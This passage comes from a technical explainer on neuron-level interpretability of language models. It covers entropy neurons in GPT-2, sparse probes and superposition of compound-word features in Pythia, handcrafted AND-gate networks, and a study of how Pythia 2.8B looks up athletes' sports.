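But the ablation results look more like a graded signal than a switch, because the effect of removing the layer falls steadily instead of jumping between two levels. This isn't decisive alone, since averages over a mixture of "on" and "off" tokens could also fall steadily. However, if the effect depended only on whether N2123 fired, the top and bottom rows would imply a rise of about 13% with four default neurons firing, well below the 19.1% that Balogh measured.

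Setting N2123 to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1% in every group, and forcing it on where it is normally off made no measurable difference. Balogh therefore calls the neuron "diagnostic, not causal". N2123 also cannot send a token to different processing, because neurons in the same layer do not affect one another and there is no layer after layer 11 to use its output.

Balogh's figure of 93–98% mutual exclusivity between N2123 and the default neurons is also weaker evidence for an either/or decision than it first appears. It is the share of tokens on which only one of the two neurons in a pair fires, out of all tokens on which at least one does, and it is high partly because the default neurons fire so often. By the same counts, default neuron N2 fires on about 32% of the tokens where N2123 fires, compared with 78% of all tokens, which is a strong negative association but not strict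 alternation.

Balogh also tested whether the strength of firing adds information, using the eight neurons in the layer whose firing rates differed most between linear and slightly nonlinear tokens. Predicting whether a token was in the most nonlinear quarter from only which of these neurons fired was 79.2% accurate, compared with 78.8% using their exact activations. Always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time. The exact activations were better at predicting the size of the layer's output, explaining 36% of the variance instead of 22%. Balogh concludes that the routing is binary and the signal continuous. The results show that on/off information is enough for a yes-or-no question, but Balogh created that question by splitting a continuous measure in two.

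### What N2123 writes

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports that the activations of N2123 in layer 11 have two modes, a large one near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. They exceed 0.1 on 70.9% of tokens and 1.0 on 11.3%. The lower mode is a weak response, not the "off" state of a switch, because an activation of 0.3 corresponds to a pre-activation of about 0.45, where GELU's gate is already two thirds open.

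These figures conflict with those in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, which used the same model and text from the same collection but found that N2123 exceeded 0.1 on only 11.3% of tokens and 1.0 on 6.2%. *Darkness Visible* applies the 0.1 cut-off to the activation's absolute value, so it also counts values between −0.1 and −0.17, the deepest part of GELU's dip. That could explain the gap at 0.1, but not the gap at 1.0 or a mode near 0.3, so it is unclear how often N2123 fires.

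*Darkness Visible* also sorts 20 neurons that are active when N2123 fires strongly into three groups, and sets each group to zero:

| Group | Neurons | Share of the output's size when N2123 fires strongly | Change in perplexity when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core (includes N2123) | 5 | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 4% | −0.3% |
| All three | 20 | – | +2.1% |

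Removing all 20 raises perplexity by much less than the 16.9% caused by removing the whole layer, so most of the layer's contribution to prediction comes from its other 3,000 or so neurons. The core group is the most puzzling because it writes more than half of the output but hardly affects perplexity. Balogh reads its write directions through the unembedding, finds that they favour "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma, and concludes that the group resets the predictions towards common words before other neurons adjust them.

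N2123 is one of the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied, and two others, N1611 and N2910, are also in the core group. All three write almost entirely into directions that the unembedding ignores, so they should produce a large output with little direct effect on any token. Every write direction has some top-ranked tokens, even when its effects on them are negligible, so the common words may reveal little about what these neurons do.

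The tiny effect of removing N2123 on perplexity is also less surprising for an entropy neuron. A neuron that adjusts confidence helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Perplexity depends on the average loss, where these effects can cancel, so removing the neuron can change many predictions while leaving perplexity about the same. Stolfo and colleagues counted increases and decreases in loss alike, so the two didn't cancel in their measure.

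Balogh suggests that the model could skip layer 11 when all seven default neurons fire. On those tokens, the layer lowers the average probability of the correct next token by 0.02, but removing it still raises perplexity by 10.1%, because perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes. The layer seems to slightly lower the probability of the correct token when it is easy to predict, while reducing the loss when it is hard to predict.

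Both of Balogh's studies focus on one small model and one collection of Wikipedia text. Balogh also checked GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large and found no clear equivalent, but tested only the neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 small. There is no reason to expect similar neurons to have the same index in separately trained models, so this result is weak evidence about whether larger models have a similar pattern elsewhere.

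## Reading small groups of neurons together

When a neuron fires on many unrelated phrases, its activation leaves open which of them is present. Several such neurons can still identify one phrase between them if they have few other triggers in common. Suppose three neurons all respond to "social security", and each also responds to phrases that at least one of the others ignores. With made-up activations, their sum might look like this:

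| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A phrase that strongly activates A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A phrase that activates B and C | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Most other phrases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any cut-off on neuron A that includes "social security" also includes the second phrase, but a cut-off of 5 on the sum includes only "social security". This applies the soft-threshold reading again one step later, with the three activations as the evidence.

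### Choosing the neurons

A k-sparse probe with k above 1 looks for such groups. It computes a weighted sum of the activations of k neurons,

score = c + β_1 a_1 + β_2 a_2 + … + β_k a_k

and predicts that the feature is present if the score is above zero. Training on labelled examples sets the constant c and the weights β. Later layers also read weighted sums of activations, so a later neuron could in principle pick up the same feature.

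The difficult part is deciding which neurons to use. One MLP layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, which can form about 92 billion groups of three. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared several ways of choosing the neurons.

The simplest way to choose the neurons is by mean difference, which ranks them by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the feature, and takes the top k. Because this method scores each neuron separately, it can choose three neurons with the same false triggers, which together are hardly better than one.

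Adaptive thresholding evaluates the neurons jointly. It trains a probe on a large set of neurons, keeps the ones with the largest weights, retrains the probe on those, and repeats until only k are left.

Provably optimal selection searches for the group of k neurons that best fits the training examples, and can prove that no other group of k fits better. This is slow, so Gurnee and colleagues ran it only on the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference. They also stopped it after a minute, often before the proof was complete.

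The table shows F1 scores averaged across models and features, using the best layer in each case. One method in the table trains a probe on many neurons with a penalty on large weights, then picks the neurons with the largest weights.

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
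| Largest probe weights | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal selection | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Choosing neurons by mean difference works almost as well as methods that take far longer. Eight random neurons score 0.755, which is better than one might expect, so a fairly good score is weak evidence that the model uses those particular neurons for the feature.

### The compound-word experiment

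A phrase like "social security" reaches the model as two tokens, although it means something quite different from either word. Tokenizers also split single words. *Softmax Linear Units* reported neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which its model received as "Libert" and "arian". The detokenization hypothesis, reviewed in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), is that early layers join such pieces into representations of whole words and phrases. There are far more common phrases than neurons in a layer, so phrases are a natural place to look for superposition.

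Gurnee and colleagues studied 21 two-word phrases, including "social security", "prime factors", "blood pressure" and "living room". They started with the thousand most common word pairs in a test sample of the Pile, Pythia's training data. They dropped pairs in which either word made the other more than 30% likely, then chose by hand those whose meaning clearly differs from that of the separate words.

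The probes used about 168,000 short passages. About a fifth ended with the target phrase, and the rest ended with a two-word phrase that shared one word with it. For the target "social security", for example, these included "social media" and "national security". Each probe took the activations at the last token as input.

Many single neurons distinguished a phrase from these half-matches almost perfectly. But in a wider sample of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases, as N111 does. This did not show up in the probing data because they contained only half-matches. *JoMA* (2023) gives similar examples from the two smallest Pythia models, including a neuron that fires on both "Every morning" and "In the realm of physics".

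Gurnee and colleagues then added up the activations of three neurons from the same layer. Each neuron responded more strongly to "social security" than to most pairs containing only one of the two words, but some unrelated phrases activated it even more strongly. The sum of the three separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other token combinations they observed. They show further examples for all 21 phrases in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B. (Layer 0 cannot detect phrases in Pythia, because its MLP receives only the current token.)

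The model may use more than three neurons to represent a phrase. As Gurnee and colleagues let the probes use more neurons, the prediction loss fell steadily up to a certain number and then stopped improving. They suggest that this number may indicate how many neurons represent a phrase. Extra neurons would help even after classification is nearly perfect, because they widen the gap between a real phrase and the strongest false alarm.

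### Why the sum works

Summing neurons' activations helps most when the neurons have different false triggers. If three neurons each fire on 1% of phrases, independently of one another, all three fire together on only one phrase in a million. But GELU has no upper limit, so a single very strong activation can still push the sum over the cut-off. The neurons' activations therefore must not be too unequal.

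Phrases also have the advantage that only one two-word phrase can end at a given token. At the word "security" in "social security", the phrase "prime factors" cannot also be present. (Phrases of different lengths can end at the same token, as "security" and "social security" do.)

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the model must not mistake it for another. A threshold handles this well, because the real feature produces a high value and the other a low one. In simultaneous interference, both features are present and their signals add up, so the model has to treat a medium and a high value as the same. This is difficult with a function like GELU that keeps rising.

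If two features are independent and each is present with probability p, exactly one is present with probability 2p(1 − p), and both are present with probability p². For p = 0.001, these probabilities are about one in 500 and one in a million. Rare features therefore seldom interfere by occurring together, and two-word phrases never do.

The evidence for a phrase is also unusually clear. A "social security" neuron needs only two cues: "security" from the current token, and "social" from an attention head that copies the previous token. Evidence that a text is French comes from many small cues and varies in strength, so a weak French signal could look like strong interference from something else. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect phrases to share neurons more easily than properties like language, for which they had found context neurons that seemed to be dedicated.

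### A handcrafted network for famous names

A small handcrafted network shows how few neurons this kind of sharing can require. It is meant to recognise eight famous athletes from a first name and a last name, and should output "famous" only if both names belong to the same person.

The first step is to give each athlete a three-digit binary code. Neuron 1 covers the athletes whose first digit is 1, neuron 2 those whose second digit is 1, and neuron 3 those whose third digit is 1. Neurons 4, 5 and 6 cover the athletes with a 0 in those same positions, in the same order. Exactly three of the six neurons therefore cover each athlete, and each neuron covers four athletes.

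| Person | Code | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 111 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Peyton Manning | 101 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Michael Jordan | 000 | 4, 5, 6 |

Each neuron then computes an AND. It gives a weight of 1 to the first and last names of its four people and has a bias of −1:

ReLU(first name is on the list + last name is on the list − 1)

A neuron's output is 1 if both the first and last name are on its list and 0 otherwise. Neuron 1 lists the names of both Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning, so it also fires for the nonexistent Peyton Ruth.

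The last step adds up the six outputs and subtracts 2.5. If the result is above zero, the network answers "famous".

| Input | Neurons that fire | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | Famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | Not famous |
| Babe Jordan | None | 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 | Not famous |

Exactly one neuron fires for each digit on which the two names' codes agree. Only a real pair agrees on all three digits, so the final cut-off removes every false match that the individual neurons let through.

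Doubling the number of people adds one digit to the code and two neurons to the network. For 64 people, the code has six digits, so 12 neurons are enough, with a cut-off of 5.5. For four people, the method needs four neurons, the same number as having one neuron per person.

These savings leave some wrong pairs close to passing. With eight people there are 56 wrong pairs, of which 24 score −0.5, another 24 score −1.5 and 8 score −2.5. A real pair scores only one vote more than the closest wrong pairs, however many people the network covers. With 64 people, 384 of the 4,032 wrong pairs are this close, and one neuron firing by mistake would be enough for the network to label any of them "famous".

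The network also works with GELU. For each matching digit, one neuron has both names on its list and one has neither, so the digit contributes 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 instead of 1. The cut-off for eight people therefore has to move from 2.5 to about 1.7.

The same neurons can identify the person. In the ReLU version, adding neurons 1, 3 and 5 gives 3 for Peyton Manning and at most 2 for any other pair of names, much like reading "social security" from three neurons. But this fails if two people are present at once. If the input contains both Babe Ruth and Michael Jordan, all six neurons fire and the network would report all eight athletes.

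### Whether training finds such codes

A network trained on the names task may learn a different design. One with six neurons learned to mix two methods. A couple of its neurons voted for famous pairs roughly as just described, and others worked in twos and used subtraction.

In the subtractive method, each first name has its own score, such as 2 for Peyton, and the matching last name has the opposite score, −2 for Manning. One neuron computes ReLU(total) and the other ReLU(−total), where the total is the sum of the two scores. Each neuron lowers the "famous" output when it fires. Peyton Manning has a total of 0, so neither neuron fires. If Ruth's score is −1, Peyton Ruth has a total of 1, and the first neuron fires. Two neurons are enough for any number of people, provided that no two people share a name. However, their outputs don't identify which famous person is present, because both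 neurons output 0 for every correct pair.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than the features it outputs. One network seemed to have learned to do this in training, computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. But *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs, and the advantage vanished without the mixing.

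Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later ran a more convincing experiment in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the source of the mixing and again trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, about two of which were nonzero at a time. With the usual squared error, the network computed only half of the functions. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well.

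The network had learned a code like the one for names. Each input activated a group of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to the groups of 10 to 12 inputs. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto the neurons of another input whose group was the same size. The network's strongest output switched to the one for the second input in every case, so the set of active neurons identified the input, regardless of their exact activations.

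This shows that training can produce shared codes, but the network is tiny and its loss differs from that of language models. The network also systematically underestimates the values it should output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this to interference, because smaller outputs also leak less into the outputs for the other inputs.

### Large weights and negative biases

Superposition should be detectable in the weights. In the earlier example of five features in two dimensions, the bias that removed the interference also weakened the real signal, and larger weights can restore that signal.

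Gurnee and colleagues work this out for n features, only one of which is present at a time. In an equivalent version of their construction, each feature is an arrow of length 1, neighbouring arrows are an angle θ apart, and one ReLU neuron reads each feature along its arrow. If the read direction has length s and the bias is b, the neuron should output 1 for its own feature and 0 for its nearest neighbours:

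s + b = 1

s cos θ + b = 0

Solving these gives s = 1 / (1 − cos θ) and b = −cos θ / (1 − cos θ).

| Features in two dimensions | Overlap of neighbours (cos θ) | Length of read direction | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.309 | 1.45 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 0.809 | 5.24 | −4.24 |
| 20 | 0.951 | 20.4 | −19.4 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 507 | −506 |

The threshold is at −b/s = cos θ, the level of the strongest interference. As more features share the space, the threshold has to rise, and the weights have to grow so that the little evidence above it still produces a full response. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off between removing interference and preserving the signal.

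Gurnee and colleagues looked for this pattern in all seven Pythia models by multiplying the length of each neuron's read direction by its bias. The early layers stood out for their large weights and strongly negative biases. They conclude that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest.

The pattern is suggestive, but it could have other causes. The construction has one neuron per feature, so it describes neurons that read from a crowded residual stream and has little direct bearing on features that share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and add that other forms of superposition might not affect the weights this way. A sharp AND gate also needs large weights and a negative bias, so a layer where each neuron detected just one phrase could show the same pattern.

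The bias parameter b is also an incomplete measure of the threshold, as Tuomi's results showed. *JoMA* likewise finds, in a theoretical analysis, that training can build a negative bias into the weights of a neuron that has no bias parameter. Differences in b between layers may therefore not match differences in their thresholds.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) provides independent evidence that models put words together early. It studied words split into two to six tokens in twelve language models. Attention heads carry a weak signal from the previous token to the last piece of the word, and the MLP in layer 1 combines that signal with the last piece. Most of the joining happened in the first 6–30% of the layers, and how far it extended depended on the model's position encoding, not its size. This matches where the weight pattern appears, but it doesn't show whether the neurons that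 join the pieces are in superposition.

### Superposition or composition

A feature that needs several neurons may have a simpler explanation than superposition. It may be composed of simpler features, each with its own neuron. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, compares the possibilities using coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, there are 16 combinations to represent:

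| Code | Neurons | What each neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One combination, such as a red circle |
| Compositional | 8 | One colour or one shape |
| Dense | 4 | An unrelated mixture of eight combinations |

The compositional and dense codes both use several neurons to represent a red circle. Each neuron has a clear meaning in the compositional code, but only the whole pattern does in the dense code. Olah argues that the two strategies compete. Features in a compositional code can occur together freely, while a dense code can represent more items only because few of them occur at once.

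We cannot distinguish these codes by a probe's accuracy. In the local code, adding up the four neurons for red shapes predicts "red" perfectly, though Olah notes that it seems wrong to say this code has a "red" feature. A 4-sparse probe would find a union of four narrower features.

Checking which neurons fire together can show whether a group is a union. Suppose a probe for "athlete" uses separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and hockey players. Normally, only one of these neurons will fire for a given athlete. If the neurons represented "athlete" in superposition, they would all tend to fire for every athlete. The three "social security" neurons respond to the phrase together, so they do not form a union.

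The same check fails for a combination of features that must all be present, such as living female footballers, because the neurons for all three properties would fire together. This is realistic because Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A 3-sparse probe would do well either way.

Checking what else each neuron responds to can help tell the two cases apart. The neuron for women should also fire on female politicians and singers, whereas a neuron in superposition should fire on things that have nothing in common. The "social security" neurons look much more like the second case. However, whether a list of phrases has something in common is partly a matter of judgement, and a researcher might miss a shared property that the model uses. Shi and colleagues conclude that the evidence rules out a union but leaves open a combination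 of finer features.

Another possibility is that the neurons are polysemantic only because the features' directions don't line up with them. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 neurons that best predicted each phrase with the 50 best of a set of random directions in the same layer. The neurons predicted the phrases better, which suggests that phrases are at least partly aligned with individual neurons. The advantage might be clearer on a harder task, since these probes only had to reject half-matches.

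An untrained layer would be a useful further comparison. Shi and colleagues describe a mathematical result showing that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs from a wide enough layer with random weights, as long as few inputs are active at once. Each AND is spread over many neurons by chance. A successful probe for "social" followed by "security" could therefore be reading something that training never specifically built. To show that the model uses the group, researchers would need to change the neurons' activations together and measure the effect on its predictions. For the compound words, the evidence came from the weights instead.

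Conclusive evidence of superposition would also require finding more features than neurons. The 21 phrases are far fewer than the 8,192 neurons in a layer of Pythia 1B. Gurnee and colleagues think it is evident that there are more features than neurons, because models respond appropriately to so many phrases and names. GPT-3, for example, has roughly 5 million neurons and probably has information about more people than that. This argument is reasonable, but it isn't a count of the features in any layer.

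Some calculations need several neurons even without superposition or composition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of multiplying two numbers, x and y, using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

A layer can approximate each square with two GELU neurons, because GELU(z) + GELU(−z) is about 0.8z² when z is small. All four neurons would then respond to mixtures of x and y, although there are only two inputs and one output. Someone examining the neurons separately might call them polysemantic, but x + y and x − y explain them exactly.

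### How the number of neurons changes with model size

To see whether larger models use smaller groups, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on all seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used adaptive thresholding to reduce k from 256 to 1 and compared the F1 scores from the best layer of each model.

On average, fewer neurons were enough in larger models, but the trend depended on the type of feature:

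| Type of feature | Change with model size |
|---|---|
| Programming languages, facts about people | Fewer neurons needed |
| Parts of speech, compound words | Little change |
| Some simple properties of the text | Fewest neurons needed in the smallest models |

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two opposing causes. The first is that larger models can learn rarer features, so facts about people may get their own neurons only once a model is big enough. Even the smallest models need parts of speech and common phrases, which would explain why these change little with model size. The second is that larger models split broad features into narrower ones, such as the different reasons for writing a word in capitals. A probe for the broad feature then has to combine several neurons instead of using one.

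The comparison favors larger models because it uses each model's best layer. The largest model has 32 layers and the smallest has 6, so the largest has more chances of a high score. This might explain part of the average trend, but it cannot explain why some simple text features became less sparse. The results also describe how many neurons a probe needs to predict a feature, which may be fewer than the model uses.

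Some properties could not be read well from a small group of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues had hoped to find a neuron for falsehood by comparing true and false completions of factual statements. Probes on small groups did poorly, and accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They think even this probe was probably detecting the model's response to an unexpected completion rather than the statement's falsehood.

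## When a feature is spread across many neurons

Three neurons were enough to identify "social security", but a probe for false statements kept improving until it used about 1,024. When a feature depends on that many neurons, reading them one at a time may explain very little. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried this approach in a study of how Pythia 2.8B, which has plain GELU neurons, maps an athlete's name to their sport.

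Names suit the purpose because a first name or surname alone is usually not enough to determine the answer. Michael Jordan played basketball, but we can infer almost nothing from that about Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. The model has to recognise the combination and retrieve a memorised fact.

### Reducing the model to five MLP layers

Google DeepMind's team gave the model one completed example, about golf, and then asked for an athlete's sport in the same format. They kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since a model guessing among three sports is right a third of the time, but few guesses would be that confident.

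They then simplified the model step by step. In the full model, attention heads at the end of the prompt fetch the sport from the position of the athlete's last name. The most important is head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20). Multiplying this head's weights by the unembedding's rows for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" gives a linear classifier that reads the sport from the residual stream at the last name. This classifier comes entirely from the model's weights, so it needs no training examples.

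| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model (100% because of the filter) | 100% |
| Classifier reads the sport at layer 16 | 98% |
| Classifier reads the sport after layer 6 | about 90% |
| Same, without the rest of the prompt or attention from layer 2 onwards | 85% |
| Same, with a two-token name as a plain sum of two vectors | 86% |

The last row covers only athletes with two-token names, so the one-point rise doesn't mean the final simplification helped. The choice of layer 6 is somewhat arbitrary, because accuracy rose fairly smoothly as the team included more layers.

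This leaves a stack of five MLP layers, numbers 2 to 6. Its input is the sum of a vector for the first name, a vector for the last name and a constant. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy the first name to the position of the last name but write it in different directions, so "Duncan" as a first name remains distinct from "Duncan" as a surname. A linear probe on this input gets the sport right about 50% of the time, which is better than the 33% expected by chance because some names are distinctive. Most of the lookup therefore happens inside the five layers.

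These layers have 51,200 neurons in total, or about 34 for each athlete, so the task alone would not force the model to share neurons between athletes. The pressure to share comes from all the other information Pythia has to store.

### Why one threshold cannot do the lookup

Layer 2 receives the two names as a sum. If we treat LayerNorm's divisor σ as a constant, a neuron there has a pre-activation of the form

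z(Michael Jordan) = f(Michael) + l(Jordan) + b

where f is the evidence from a first name, l is the evidence from a last name, and b is the bias plus any other constant. Suppose that the neuron should fire for Michael Jordan and for Tim Duncan, another basketball player, but not for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Adding the pre-activations for the two real players gives

z(Michael Jordan) + z(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael) + l(Jordan) + f(Tim) + l(Duncan) + 2b

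The right-hand side contains the same terms as the sum for the two mismatched names, so

z(Michael Jordan) + z(Tim Duncan) = z(Michael Duncan) + z(Tim Jordan)

If both real players exceed a threshold t, the left-hand side is greater than 2t. The two mismatched names must then also sum to more than 2t, so at least one of them exceeds t, whatever the weights and bias.

For example, let Michael contribute 3, Tim 1, Jordan 2 and Duncan 3, with a bias of −3.5:

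| Name | Evidence | Pre-activation | Above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 3 + 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Tim Duncan | 1 + 3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Michael Duncan | 3 + 3 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Tim Jordan | 1 + 2 | −0.5 | No |

The neuron responds most strongly to Michael Duncan, a player who doesn't exist. Raising the threshold enough to exclude him would first exclude Tim Duncan and then Michael Jordan.

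The problem grows with the number of athletes. Suppose a neuron fires for 100 athletes, no two of whom share a name. There are 9,900 ways to combine one athlete's first name with another's last name. Each pair of athletes produces two of these combinations, and the neuron must fire on at least one of them, so it has at least 4,950 false alarms.

A varying σ allows only a small exception. A neuron with a negative bias could reject both mismatched names if their σ values added up to more than those of the real names, because dividing by a larger σ weakens the evidence.

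Several neurons together can overcome the restriction. In the handcrafted network for famous names, each neuron also fired for some wrong pairs, but only the correct pairs made enough neurons fire. Neurons in later layers can also overcome it, because their input includes both the sum of the names and the outputs of earlier neurons.

### Testing whether single neurons combine the names

Google DeepMind's team first considered a version of the voting scheme that they call single-step detokenization. Each neuron covers a set of athletes and computes something like "(Michael or Tim) and (Jordan or Duncan)". It then outputs every fact stored in the model about those athletes. The neuron sometimes fires wrongly, as for Tim Jordan, and it mixes facts about Michael Jordan with facts about Tim Duncan, but these errors largely cancel across the many neurons that each athlete activates.

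This would suit the soft-threshold reading well, because each neuron's evidence would be a list of names and its threshold would require one name from each half of the list. It also makes predictions that the team could test.

If each neuron works directly from the names, the five layers should not need one another's outputs. To test this, the team mean-ablated the path between each pair of layers, replacing one layer's output with its average only in the input to the other layer. Performance dropped significantly, especially for paths that start at layer 2. The damage was clearer in the model's loss than in its accuracy, as expected when many components contribute to an answer and removing one rarely changes which sport ranks first.

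The team regard this as weak evidence against the hypothesis, because layer 2 could be doing something trivial that later neurons depend on. Suppose it always doubles the last name's vector. A neuron in layer 3 could then have a threshold suited to the doubled vector. Ablating the path would halve that evidence and push the neuron below its threshold, even though layer 2 had not recognised anyone.

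If the same neurons recognise Michael Jordan whatever the question, they should matter for every fact about him. Google DeepMind's team found nine facts about him that the model got right, including his sport, his team, his shirt number, the year he entered the NBA and his role in *Space Jam*. They mean-ablated each neuron in the five layers, one at a time, and measured how the log-probability of each correct answer changed. They then checked pairs of facts to see whether the neurons that mattered for one also mattered for the other.

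The correlations were very low. The only two facts with a moderate correlation were the years he joined the NBA (1984) and played at the Olympics (1992), perhaps because both answers are years. Even "basketball" and "NBA" did not depend on the same neurons to any notable degree.

This result is strong evidence against neurons that write everything about an athlete at once, but it doesn't rule out neurons that respond to Michael Jordan and write only some of the facts about him. The test also covers only one person, and later parts of a model sometimes compensate for an ablated neuron, which can distort the measured effects. In scatter plots, the team saw no sign of a few important shared neurons, which a low correlation could hide among thousands of irrelevant ones.

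The team also asked whether the neurons that supply the sport compute the AND themselves. They used the non-linear excess, which is the value for both cues, minus the values for each cue alone, plus the value for neither. The cues are the first name Michael and the last name Jordan, and each value is an average over all names of that kind. The simple AND gate GELU(a + b − 1) has an excess of 0 before GELU and 0.68 after it, so the neuron's own GELU produces the entire excess.

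Suppose that a second neuron reads the first one's output with a weight of 1.5 and no bias. Its pre-activation is 1.26 when both names are present, 0 when only one is, and −0.24 when neither is, so the excess is already 1.02 before the second neuron applies GELU, which raises it to just 1.03. Someone who saw only the second neuron's activation would call it an AND gate for Michael Jordan, but the first neuron produced nearly all of the excess.

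To separate these cases in Pythia, the team measured how much each neuron's excess changed across its GELU. They used about 100 first names and 100 last names in every combination, which gives one name with both halves of "Michael Jordan", about 100 with each half alone, and about 10,000 with neither. They kept the neurons whose excess increased, multiplied each increase by the neuron's direct effect on L16H20, and added the results. This total is the part of the AND that individual neurons compute and pass directly to the head.

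For the median athlete, it was about 23% of the full excess in the classifier's output. Most of the AND therefore depends on earlier neurons whose outputs other neurons in the stack build on. The team consider this strong evidence against single-step detokenization.

The exact percentage depends on several judgement calls. In many neurons, the excess was negative before GELU and near zero afterwards, because GELU set everything close to zero. This would look like an increase, so the team treated a negative excess before GELU as zero. But this could miss neurons that use GELU's dip to compute an AND, giving a slightly negative output for partial matches and zero for the full name. Attempts to allow for this did not bring the share anywhere near 100%.

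The 23% figure is consistent with the neurons acting as soft thresholds. But for most of the lookup, the evidence they receive is the output of other neurons that are hard to interpret, rather than a list of names.

### The baseball neuron

Neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045) did stand out, responding more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. Google DeepMind reports an AUROC of 89.3%, where 50% is chance.

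The model also uses this neuron, which raises the logit of "baseball" and lowers that of "football" through attention head L16H20. The table gives the full model's loss on baseball players and converts each loss into a typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct answer.

| Neuron L5N6045 | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.167 | 85% |
| Mean-ablated | 0.284 | 75% |
| Set to zero | 0.559 | 57% |

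This is a large effect for one neuron out of 51,200, although the model still usually gets the answer right without it. Mean ablation is the fairer test here because later layers may rely on the neuron's average contribution.

The neuron may partly amplify a baseball signal from earlier layers. Its read and write directions have a cosine of 0.456, compared with a typical magnitude of about 0.02 for two random directions in a 2,560-dimensional stream. Its read direction also has a cosine of 0.22 with the direction that makes L16H20 promote "baseball". To test how much the neuron depends on amplification, the team removed the write direction, the L16H20 direction and a direction for baseball relative to the other sports from the neuron's input. Its AUROC fell only from 88.7% to 83%, so the neuron mostly uses other evidence, though this could include an earlier baseball signal in another direction.

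The label fits less well on ordinary text. In news articles, the neuron responds to baseball and to some extent to other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also responds to "External" in the heading "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". The Google DeepMind team did not identify the article with the heading, so it could have been about baseball. A reader of the team's post suggested that "goal" points to soccer and therefore counts as evidence against American football, which the neuron suppresses. That is a reasonable guess, but the team considered it fairly likely that the neuron isn't monosemantic.

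*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports candidates for even more specific neurons, which respond to one named person, place or organisation, in the early MLP layers of seven models from five families. Suppressing such a neuron made the model forget facts about that entity in particular, and activating a single neuron was often enough to steer the model towards facts about that entity. Some of these neurons also responded to aliases, acronyms, misspellings and names in other languages.

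This seems to conflict with the result for Michael Jordan, where different facts depended on different neurons. The studies are hard to compare because one searched for the most selective neurons and the other tested all the neurons that might matter for Jordan. The main example in the 2026 study, Qwen2.5-7B, is also larger and has gated neurons. A model could have dedicated neurons for some entities and not for others. In either case, a neuron that gives access to facts about Paris doesn't have to store those facts.

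### Hashing the names first

Google DeepMind's team then considered a two-stage alternative, which they call hash and lookup. In computing, a hash function gives similar inputs unrelated, random-looking outputs. On this hypothesis, the first few MLP layers do something similar, turning the sum for "Michael Jordan" into a vector nearly at right angles to the vector for every other name, including "Michael Duncan". Later layers then look up the facts that belong to each vector.

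Hashing makes it possible to use a single threshold. Suppose the names' vectors have length 1 and are exactly at right angles to each other. A baseball neuron can then use the sum of all the baseball players' vectors as its read direction. Every baseball player provides 1 unit of evidence and every other name provides 0, so a threshold at 0.5 separates them. Michael Duncan no longer gets any evidence from sharing names with Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan.

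Vectors that are only nearly at right angles interfere with each other. If 500 of the athletes play baseball and the vectors are random directions in 2,560 dimensions, the typical interference is √(500/2560), or about 0.44. A threshold at 0.5 would then misclassify about 13% of the athletes in each group. Even a textbook lookup neuron built this way would be a noisy detector. Training could, however, find a better read direction than a plain sum of the vectors.

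The hypothesis also explains why different facts about Michael Jordan depend on different neurons. A "plays basketball" neuron and a "plays for a Chicago team" neuron can read the same vector without having anything else in common.

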